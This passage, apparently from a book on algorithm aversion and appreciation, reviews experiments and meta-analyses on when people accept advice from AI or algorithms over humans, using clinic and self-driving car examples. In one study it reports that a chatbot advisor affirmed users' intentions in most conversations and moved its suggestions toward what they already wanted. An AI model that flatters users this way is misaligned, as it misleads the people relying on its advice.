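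These participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and seeing one can make people less willing to use it. The human advisors were also ordinary people. In the second photograph experiment, the human advice supposedly came from a single unknown participant, so anyone who assumed that an algorithm used more information had a good reason to favor it.

A further experiment with 671 people made the quality of the advice explicit. Participants learned that the human advice came from one person chosen at random from a group of 314, and that the algorithm's advice used the estimates of all 314. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weights were about 0.5 for the person and almost 1 for the algorithm, so participants underweighted the person by about 0.26 and the algorithm by about 0.66. Staff who rely more on an AI than on their colleagues may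 therefore still rely on it too little.

### Experienced forecasters

Experts used advice less than laypeople did. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament, and again only the label differed.

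The public gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave less than the usual weight of 0.30 to advice under either label. Their behavior was closer to a general reluctance to take advice than to a dislike of algorithms.

Logg and colleagues scored the three event forecasts with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to the event and to its opposite. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. For example, the advice gave Tesla a 20 percent chance of reaching the target, and Tesla missed it, so the advice scored 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The public and the professionals were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from humans. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the public was more accurate than the professionals, who had ignored most of the advice.

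The evidence that experts discounted advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate. Only three events determined the scores, and two nearly turned out differently. Tesla missed the target by fewer than 4,000 vehicles, and the sanctions came two days before the end of the year. The advice had put the probability of sanctions at 12 percent, so someone who started with a higher probability did better by ignoring it. The professionals were also older than the public sample, and all but three were men, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups.

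### Human involvement and stated accuracy

People may not accept advice more readily when a human has helped to produce it. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and human-in-the-loop systems, which combined the two. Participants expected the human-in-the-loop systems to be the most accurate, but did not use advice from them more than advice from the other sources.

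Participants used every kind of source more when Cillo and colleagues told them how accurate it was, and they used the more accurate sources most. People who thought a given source was more accurate also gave its advice more weight. Beliefs about accuracy therefore seem to matter, but the general impression that human involvement improves a system was too weak to affect how much people relied on it.

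The clinic would therefore do better to publish its AI's error rate than to advertise that a doctor checks the results. The rate has to be measured on the process the clinic actually uses, since adding a reviewer can lower accuracy as well as raise it. It should also be broken down by type of case, because a doctor who learns only that the AI is right 98 percent of the time may weigh its advice equally on the 40 doubtful results and the 360 safe ones.

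### When the AI sometimes withholds advice

An AI can pass its doubtful cases to a person without suggesting an answer. This saves the person from some bad advice, but it might also change how they treat the advice the AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, of which two were sound.

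One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned in advance that the AI would give advice only when its input would be useful. On two of decisions three to six, chosen at random, this group saw the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation for an option they had not chosen, and Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often they switched to it. All the advice was sound, and nobody found out whether their answers were right.

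Wolczynski and colleagues classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest as experts. Among these experts, acceptance was 38.2 percent for those who always received advice and 53.3 percent for those from whom the AI sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4 percent and 68.1 percent. Experts and non-experts clearly responded differently to the AI withholding advice, but the drop among non-experts was small enough to be due to chance.

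Withholding advice at times seems to have prevented a decline in how often the self-rated experts accepted the AI's corrections. Before the first gap in advice, when their initial answers were wrong, both groups accepted the correction about equally often, 57 percent of the time with constant advice and 61 percent with gaps. Afterward, acceptance fell to 41 percent in the group with constant advice and was 67 percent in the group with gaps.

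The proposed explanation is that confident people tire of the mental effort of reconciling each recommendation with an opinion they already hold. Less confident people find the decision itself hard, so losing the advice gives them no relief. Participants' ratings of their own mental effort fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts reported 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 when the advice had gaps, while everyone else reported 2.81 in both conditions.

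However, effort explains only a small part of the result. In the statistical model, the reduction in effort raised acceptance among self-rated experts by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a total difference of 15.1. Participants rated their effort after finishing, so those who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as easier.

Irritation is another possible explanation. On the two decisions where one group received no advice, the AI recommended one of two sound options to the other group, even to people who had already chosen the alternative. Confident people might resent an AI that tells them to change a good answer. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but with only 115 experts across both conditions, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

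People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded when the AI withheld advice, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. The self-rated experts may therefore have been more like confident amateurs than like the national security professionals. If the result holds in the workplace, an AI that withholds doubtful advice should suit confident specialists better than nervous beginners. The experiment withheld good advice at random, which deprives people of help on those decisions, so a real system would have to withhold mostly bad advice for its users to benefit.

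### Averages across hundreds of results

Three meta-analyses from 2025 cover a much wider range of responses to AI, including ratings, feelings and choices as well as advice taking. They express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to an AI and to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative d means people responded more favorably to the human.

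*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that, on average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to an AI would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44 percent of the time. The results vary widely, and a new one could plausibly fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78 (*Descriptive Statistics*, the statistical output accompanying the analysis). The average is therefore of little use for predicting how people will respond to a particular system.

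The average has moved toward zero, but not equally for every kind of response.

| Response | Before 2010 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments, for example of competence | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behavior | −0.71 | No estimate | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| All responses | −0.33 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.12 |

In the most recent period, people rated AI about as competent as humans but still felt and behaved somewhat less favorably toward it. The newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so the table provides little evidence about how people respond to the much more capable systems of 2026.

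Which human the AI is compared with matters as much as the period. The average was −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert, as it was in about 80 percent of the results, and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. Logg and colleagues mostly compared their algorithms with ordinary participants, which explains much of why they found appreciation while the overall average shows aversion.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues tried to explain the variation by whether the AI seems more capable than a person at the task and whether the task seems to need personal treatment. They divided earlier results according to coders' answers to these two questions. The results came from 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). The table shows the average d in each group when Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the median rating,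 which was one of several checks on their main analysis.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Greater need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People favored the AI only when it seemed more capable and the task did not seem personal. The pattern held when Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results or excluded the weaker studies. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but therapy and job interviews do not. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, which AI can do as well as people or better but patients regard as personal. It adds that people can disagree about whether a task is personal. A recruiter may see sorting résumés as an impersonal chore, while the applicants see it as a judgment about them.

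The framework helps predict where people will resist a system, but it partly restates the result. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI doing a job may also be inclined to call the AI less capable and the job more personal. A favorable average also does not guarantee a favorable response. Even for capable AI on impersonal tasks, Qin and colleagues expect 80 percent of results to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. The meta-analyses disagree about robots. MIT reports that physical robots attract more appreciation than software, while Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger aversion to robots (−0.83), though from only 13 results.

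Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from about 119,000 people and found an average effect of −0.15. With other features of the AI, the task and the study held constant, acceptance was 0.475 higher when people thought the AI more capable than humans, and 0.335 lower when the AI carried out the task than when it only gave advice. Only 21 results involved an AI that people thought more capable than humans. Zehnle and colleagues similarly found an average effect of −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. People who willingly listen to an AI may therefore object when an organization lets it act alone.

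The three teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Most of the results also concern people's preferences, and none of these averages shows whether people who preferred a human made better decisions.

### How the outcome and the setting change the answer

Li and colleagues found slightly more aversion in behavior (−0.17) than in attitudes (−0.12), but the difference could be due to chance. When they held the other features constant, behavioral measures were 0.27 less favorable to AI than attitudinal ones. Zehnle and colleagues found a hint of the opposite in a narrower group of 67 behavioral outcomes, which averaged −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest. The results may disagree because the two teams defined behavior differently. Li and colleagues included intentions to use an AI, and people do not always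 do what they intend.

Rewards for good performance seem to make people more willing to use AI. Li and colleagues estimated that such incentives raised acceptance by 0.36, perhaps because a reward leads people to care less about who gives the answer and more about whether it is right. Zehnle and colleagues found a much smaller difference (−0.16 with real incentives and −0.22 without), which could easily be due to chance.

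There is too little evidence from real settings to settle the matter. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their 21 field results average −0.25, slightly more negative than the −0.21 average for all other settings. Li and colleagues had only seven results from real-world settings. Nearly all the data in these averages come from people who responded to a description or a short task, with no lasting relationship to the AI and often nothing to lose.

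A recent experiment shows how far ratings and behavior can diverge. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The AI and human advisors received similar instructions. Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully which kind of advisor they had, but only 64 percent of those with a human advisor believed this. The main results were the same among that 64 percent.

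People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. These differences were several times larger than the averages in the meta-analyses and in the opposite direction. The AI wrote about eight times as much as they did and more often gave facts and reasons. According to Maier and colleagues, it also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisors.

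People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no conversation, differences small enough to be chance. One reason may be that the advice was so similar. When advisors suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from people. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly what it would do, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions moved toward what the participants had in mind.

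The result is good evidence that high ratings need not change a decision, but much weaker evidence that people gave the two advisors equal weight. If someone plans to donate £28 and is advised to give £36, raising the weight of advice from 0.30 to 0.45, as the algorithm label did in the first photograph experiment, would increase the donation by £1.20. The uncertainty in each group's average was far larger, at about £4 in either direction.

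## How people judge an AI that makes mistakes

Most of the participants who gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's had never seen that algorithm make a mistake. But people who work with an AI see its mistakes regularly. The clinic's doctor, for example, catches about five of the original AI's errors a day. After a few weeks, the doctor has seen dozens of the AI's errors and perhaps very few of a colleague's.

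### Confidence after a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied how people react to an algorithm's mistakes, in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the basic version, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a past student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts, and participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model.

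In the next stage, one group of participants predicted the success of 15 students and learned the right answer after each prediction. A second group saw only the model's 15 predictions and the right answers. A third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile. The choice applied to all ten, so nobody could overrule the model for individual students.

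In two of the experiments, participants instead ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They practiced on ten states, then made one paid prediction, which earned $1 if it was exact and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Another experiment kept the task about students but replaced the participant's own predictions with those of an earlier participant. The table covers the four experiments that varied what people saw. Confidence is on a five-point scale, and each loss of confidence compares people who had seen that forecaster's results with people who had not.

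| Task and human alternative | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Confidence lost in the model | Confidence lost in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own predictions | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Students, another participant's predictions | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Airline passengers, own predictions | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 0.2 | 0.0 |
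| Airline passengers, repeated with more people | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The model was more accurate every time, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. In the first experiment, people who had seen both forecasters perform chose the model roughly 40 percentage points less often than people who had not seen the model perform. The gap was a little over 20 points when the alternative was another participant and about 15 points in the airline experiments. These figures are estimates calculated from the published test statistics.

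Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model beat the human. Even these 610 were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it, although in the smaller airline experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Their choice cost them a little money. In the first experiment, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

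Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human perform clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's mistakes were larger on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. They did not match individual mistakes, but because the human's were larger, matching them would probably have widened the difference.

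Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had watched the model expected 15 exact answers from it, and people who had practiced on their own expected 8 from themselves. Experience therefore roughly halved both expectations, bringing them closer to the truth. People's confidence in themselves hardly changed, which is harder to justify because they had just learned how often they were wrong.

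After seeing the model, participants were on average about as confident in it as in the human, but most of them chose the human. Even among those with equal confidence in both, most chose the human. The model had to seem better than the human before most people would choose it.

In the remaining experiment, all 206 people saw both forecasters, but they were paid in different ways. Some earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles, some earned $1 for each within 20, and some earned more the smaller their average error was. People with the lenient 20-percentile target chose the model least often. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67). A looser accuracy requirement can therefore make people more inclined to keep a task, because the task looks easy enough to do without help.

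### An aversion to errors or to algorithms

These results concern people who have seen an algorithm fail and do not show a general dislike of algorithms. Dietvorst and his colleagues have since stressed that most participants with no information about the model's performance chose it, as most people did in Logg and colleagues' airline experiment.

People's attachment to their own opinions could also explain the aversion, a possibility that *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* credits to Logg and colleagues. In four of the five experiments from 2015, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgment. In the other, the alternative was another participant's predictions, so this attachment could not play a role, but people still turned away from the model after seeing it perform. The gap was only about half as large as in the matching experiment with participants'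 own predictions. Probably, attachment to one's own opinion accounts for part of the original result and a harsher response to the algorithm's errors accounts for the rest.

### Comparing the AI with a goal

In *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016), Dietvorst offers an explanation for why people treat humans and algorithms unequally. He proposes that people use their existing method by default, usually human judgment, and consider separately whether to adopt the alternative. They then ask whether the algorithm meets a performance goal, when they should ask whether it would do better than the human. In one of his studies, as described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept their own forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm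 would beat them.

Suppose a clinic's manager wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments with 95 percent accuracy. The receptionist is right 80 percent of the time and an AI is right 90 percent of the time. Over 1,000 appointments, the receptionist makes 200 wrong predictions and the AI makes 100, but meeting the goal would require no more than 50. If the manager compares the AI only with the goal, he rejects it for being 5 points short and keeps the receptionist, who is 15 points short. He would avoid 100 errors if he compared the AI with the receptionist and chose the more accurate of the two.

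The second manager mistakenly applies the goal only to the new method. The decision would stay the same if the vendor improved the AI to 94 percent, or if the receptionist's accuracy fell to 60 percent. It also depends on which method the clinic happened to use first. If the AI had always made these predictions, the manager would use the same reasoning to keep it and reject the receptionist.

An accuracy requirement is useful when the clinic can reject both the receptionist and the AI. If the clinic plans to give away the appointments of patients it expects to miss them, and can tolerate errors in no more than 5 percent of cases, neither is accurate enough. The clinic should then drop the plan or find a more accurate method. But an accuracy requirement is never a reason to prefer the less accurate of the two.

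People can set goals far higher than anyone could reach. In the larger airline experiment, even participants who had practiced and watched the model expected it to get about 16 states exactly right, more than twice the true number. In *People's Performance Goals Shape Their Use of Predictive Algorithms*, Dietvorst (2024) builds a broader framework on the premise that expected performance is the main influence on whether people use a predictive algorithm. If so, the clinic should publish the receptionist's error rate next to the AI's, because an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time seems poor compared with a goal of 5 percent but good compared with a receptionist who is wrong 20 percent of the time.

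*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* offers some support for this. In its experiments, people learned how large the AI's or the human's earlier error had been, and aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. In the 2015 airline experiments, by contrast, people who could see for themselves that their error was nearly twice the model's still avoided the model. Perhaps a stated error rate is easier to compare than a series of individual misses.

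### Why people prize a near-perfect answer

People's judgments of the size of an error also differ from the measures used in most statistical models. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing sensitivity. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12.

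Diminishing sensitivity to error can make a less accurate, variable forecaster look better than a more accurate, steady one. Suppose the clinic needs to predict how many minutes each patient will wait. The AI is always off by 4 minutes. The receptionist is exactly right 40 percent of the time and off by 10 minutes the other 60 percent, for an average error of 6 minutes. If the penalty for an error of e minutes is e^α, then α sets how quickly the penalty grows. An α of 1 counts every minute equally, a higher α gives large errors more weight, and an α between 0 and 1 gives diminishing sensitivity.

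| How errors count | AI's average penalty | Receptionist's average penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (α = 2) | 16 | 60 | AI |
| In proportion (α = 1) | 4 | 6 | AI |
| Square root (α = 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.9 | Receptionist |
| Every miss counts the same (α near 0) | 1 | 0.6 | Receptionist |

With the same two forecasters, the preference switches to the receptionist when α falls below about 0.56, because α determines how much a miss of 10 minutes matters compared with a miss of 4.

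Whether it is reasonable to prefer the receptionist depends on the actual consequences of the errors. If someone has to reconstruct a damaged record number, an answer that is off by 4 is as useless as one that is off by 10, so a person who is exactly right 40 percent of the time is the better choice. Variation is also valuable when people can recognize a good answer and easily discard a bad one. For a drug dose, however, a large error may do far more harm than several small ones. The top row of the table then applies, the steady AI is much better, and a person who chooses the variable forecaster is putting the satisfaction of being right ahead of the patient's safety.

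In one experiment described by Chicago Booth, Dietvorst and Bharti's participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Dietvorst says there that human forecasters are a little worse on average, "but they could do anything".

The same preference implies that people will resist algorithms most where the future is hardest to predict. In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti gave people tasks with different amounts of randomness and let them choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As randomness increased, perfect predictions became rarer for both the participants and the algorithm, but more participants chose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognized that the algorithm was more accurate on average,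 because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that better technology alone will not persuade people to use algorithms in uncertain fields such as investing and medicine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. A better AI can remove avoidable errors, but no AI can predict the random part of an outcome, so near-perfect answers may remain unattainable.

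However, this explanation does not account for the 2015 results. In the larger airline experiment, every group, including those that tended to reject the model, thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among people who expected more perfect answers from the model, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. People seem to reject algorithms both because they hope for perfection and because they are intolerant of errors they see an algorithm make.

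### How far people will go for an exact answer

Dietvorst examined this preference further in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, a later paper in *Management Science* that reports 16 studies. In one, people rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with predictions that missed by 0 to 5 units. The first unit of error lowered their rating by 2.3 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.95.

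Other studies in the paper asked people to choose between two models after watching both make predictions.

| Model that is sometimes exact | Alternative | Chose the model that is sometimes exact |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 8 times in 9, off by 9 once | Off by 1 eight times, off by 8 once | 87% |
| Exact 6 times in 9, off by 3, 7 and 11 | Never exact, but with a smaller average squared error | 87% |
| Exact 2 times in 10, off by 4 four times, off by 8 four times | Always off by 1 | 8% |

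The first choice is easy to defend, since the model that is usually exact also has a smaller average error. The second cost people money. Dietvorst paid participants according to squared error, so they would have earned about $1.07 on average with the model that was never exact and about $1.01 with the model that was often exact. The third choice shows that, for most people, the preference for exact answers has limits. When the alternative was never off by more than 1, only 8 percent chose the model that was occasionally perfect.

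These choices do not seem to come from confusion about numbers. In two related studies, people saw how often each outcome had occurred and predicted the next one. Those who scored higher on a short test of numerical skill were more likely to predict the most common outcome, which gives the best chance of being exactly right.

All of these studies concern single predictions. Dietvorst points out that people might weigh errors differently when they set a policy for many cases. This could cause conflict inside an organization. The clinic's manager, who sees the average over thousands of forecasts, wants to avoid large errors, while each patient wants their one forecast to be right.

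### How safe a self-driving car must be

Self-driving cars must meet a demanding goal in an uncertain environment. Dietvorst warns in the Chicago Booth account that people may reject cars that drive better than humans because the cars are not perfect. In 2020, he and Bharti noted that most Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, while research suggested that adopting them early could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

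Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region. Self-driving cars that could replace them today would kill 80, and each year of development would lower that number by 10. If the public refuses the cars until they are 90 percent safer than human drivers, it waits seven years. Human drivers kill 700 people in that time, 350 more than would have died if the region had switched at once.

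This example assumes that everyone knows how safe the cars are, which is hard to establish in practice. Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so a car that appears 20 percent safer after a short trial could still be more dangerous than a human driver. A single software fault could also affect every car at once. Both are good reasons to require a margin of safety, though not perfection, and the margin should be larger for cars that have had less testing.

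The experiments on visible errors suggest another disadvantage of switching early. If self-driving cars killed 80 people a year, all 80 deaths would be widely reported, and the public might abandon the cars even though human drivers had killed more. The experiments used students and airline passengers, so they cannot show how strong that reaction would be on real roads.

People sometimes hold self-driving cars to a standard they don't apply to human learners. The Association for Psychological Science describes work by Julian De Freitas and others on "driverless dilemmas", in which a car must choose whom to harm. De Freitas and his colleagues call these dilemmas a distraction for engineers and policymakers. Driving instructors teach beginners how to avoid harming anyone, not whom to kill in a forced choice, and the researchers think self-driving cars should have the same goal.

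### Letting people adjust the answer

The best-tested way to get people to accept an imperfect algorithm is to let them change its answers slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a math test from nine facts about each student. All participants learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn more money by predicting more accurately.

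In the first experiment, 288 people each predicted the scores of 20 students. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. That rose to 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. The low 32 percent fits the idea that people judge an algorithm against a goal. Participants knew that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles, which sounds like a lot, but nobody had told them how far off their own predictions would be.

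A further experiment with 816 people tested how much control they needed.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Letting people adjust the model's answer by up to 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust it by up to 10, and they typically used only about half of the change they were allowed. They seem to want some control but not to care much about the amount. Groups that could adjust the model also made smaller errors overall, because more of their members used it.

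People's adjustments made the model's predictions less accurate. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned how 818 people would make their first ten predictions. People who had to use the model unchanged made the smallest errors, people who could adjust it freely made clearly larger ones, and those with a 10-percentile limit came in between. An organization that can require its staff to use a more accurate algorithm would therefore lose accuracy by letting them adjust it in this way, but allowing adjustments helps when people are free to refuse the algorithm.

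For the next ten predictions, participants chose their own method.

| Method chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 percentiles |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 percentiles |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 percentiles |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 percentiles |

People selected themselves into these groups, so the method may not explain all of the differences. Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how much error adjustments can add before they cancel the benefit of wider use. Suppose 47 percent of staff would use the unchanged model, with an error of 18.2 percentiles, and the rest would rely on themselves, with an error of 24.5. The average error is then 21.5. If permission to adjust raises use to 70 percent, the average still improves as long as the adjusted predictions have an error below about 20.3. Adjustments can therefore add about 2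 percentiles of error. In this experiment, free adjustment would add about that much, while limited adjustment would add none.

The type of limit on people's changes also matters. An earlier draft of the paper includes an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked states by number of airline passengers. Letting people change 10 of 20 predictions by any amount raised use of the model from 47 to 77 percent, but their accuracy did not improve, and they moved too far from the model on the predictions they changed. Letting them change every prediction by up to 5 ranks raised use to 75 percent and seemed to reduce errors slightly.

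People also reacted less strongly to mistakes when they could adjust the model. In the third experiment, participants learned after the first ten predictions how large their errors had been. The earlier draft reports that only those who had to use the model unchanged became clearly less satisfied and less confident. When choosing a method for the next round, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to rely on it completely, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been able to. However, the people who could not adjust the model had made no predictions of their own, so they had not learned how difficult the task was.

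The effect also occurs with predictions made by people. In another experiment, 2,014 people were each offered predictions from either an algorithm or an earlier participant, and read that these missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Permission to adjust each prediction by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the algorithm from 46 to 69 percent and use of the person's predictions from 21 to 41 percent. Being able to adjust predictions overcomes a reluctance to commit to anyone else's imperfect judgment. With the same stated error, people were also about twice as willing to rely on an algorithm as on another participant, which is further evidence that they do not simply dislike algorithms.

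Letting people adjust an algorithm's answer only slightly has a serious drawback when they know something the algorithm does not. Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied supply-chain companies and found that experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy, while their small ones did not help. A tight limit therefore allows only the kind of adjustment that didn't help. If the clinic's doctor knows that a patient has just started a drug that distorts the test, the doctor must be able to overrule the AI completely. Many decisions also can't be adjusted slightly, such as whether the clinic phones the patient.

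### Changing which errors people see

Another approach is to change the pattern of an algorithm's errors without changing its average accuracy. In one study in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine", which combined three inputs and then added or subtracted 1 at random. One group saw a model that ignored the random part and was always off by 1. The other saw a model that guessed the random part, so it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both models had the same average error and expected earnings.

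After 20 practice rounds, 36 percent of people chose the steady model over their own predictions, and 51 percent chose the model that guessed and was sometimes exactly right. People's own predictions missed by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 had beaten the model in practice. More people therefore made the choice that would earn them more when the model was sometimes exactly right, but about half still preferred their own judgment after seeing that model do better.

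This approach would be dangerous where large errors do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the error, the steady model's average harm is 1 and the guessing model's is 2. A clinic that chose the guessing model so that its doctors would accept its advice would double the average harm from errors when they followed it.

Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people may be more willing to use machine-learning systems, because a system that improves with experience might seem more capable of eventually giving a near-perfect answer. He had not tested this. The idea fits the 2015 experiments, in which participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People might lose less confidence in an AI that visibly corrects its errors than they did in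 those fixed models.

Hiding an AI's errors would be a bad choice for the clinic, even though it would be the simplest way to avoid the reaction to visible mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people should be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. In all of these experiments, the algorithm was more accurate than the participants, so anything that increased its use improved the results. But a doctor who never sees the AI's errors cannot notice when it is no longer the more accurate of the two.

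## Whether higher stakes make people refuse AI

In the experiments on visible errors, a wrong prediction cost a participant at most a dollar, while a misfiled potassium result can kill a patient. Higher stakes could make people either more or less willing to use an algorithm. If people reject algorithms on instinct, serious consequences should make them think harder and pick the more accurate option. But if they reject algorithms because they are uneasy about leaving anything important to a machine, serious consequences should make them more determined to rely on a person.

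In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) expected people to think harder when the stakes were higher. They relied on research showing that people put more effort into a decision when the outcome matters and the task looks manageable. In one experiment they cite, participants performed better after learning that their answers would help research on Alzheimer's disease. Comparing two success rates takes very little effort, so a little extra care should have been enough for people to choose the better option.

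### Six services with the same odds

They tested this in 2020 on 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany. Each student played a businessperson offering one service and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the experts 60 percent. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card from a pack of ten, which the students could see, decided the outcome. Seven cards won for the algorithm and six for the experts. Choosing the experts therefore lowered a student's expected bonus from €2.80 to €2.40.

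Only the service differed between students. Before choosing, each student rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10.

| Group | Services, with average seriousness | Chose the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | MRI scans (9.4), driving (8.9), criminal case files (8.7) | 49.3% of 71 students |
| Trivial | Recipe selection (7.9), dating (6.3), weather forecasts (5.5) | 29.2% of 72 students |

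The students did the opposite of what Filiz and his colleagues predicted. If the stakes made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 1.4 percent of the time (p = 0.014). With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

The bigger problem is that the services differ in more than their stakes. Weather forecasters have relied on computers for decades, while few people in 2020 had ridden in a driverless car. Judging a criminal case raises moral questions that choosing a recipe does not. The students also did not consider the "trivial" services trivial, and they rated recipe selection less than a point below criminal case files.

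Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by testing all ten ways of dividing six services into two groups of three. Only the division by seriousness gave a significant difference at the usual 0.05 level, though a division by how often machines already do the job came close (p = 0.056). But swapping one service from each group turns any of these divisions into any other, so six services can't show which feature the students were responding to.

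They also found that the share of students choosing the algorithm was 3.9 percentage points lower for each extra point in their seriousness rating, whichever service they had read about. They argue that this result does not depend on how they grouped the services, but it has much the same weakness, because a student's rating depends heavily on the service. Since students gave their ratings just before choosing, the rating question may also have made them think about disaster.

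### One decision, two levels of consequence

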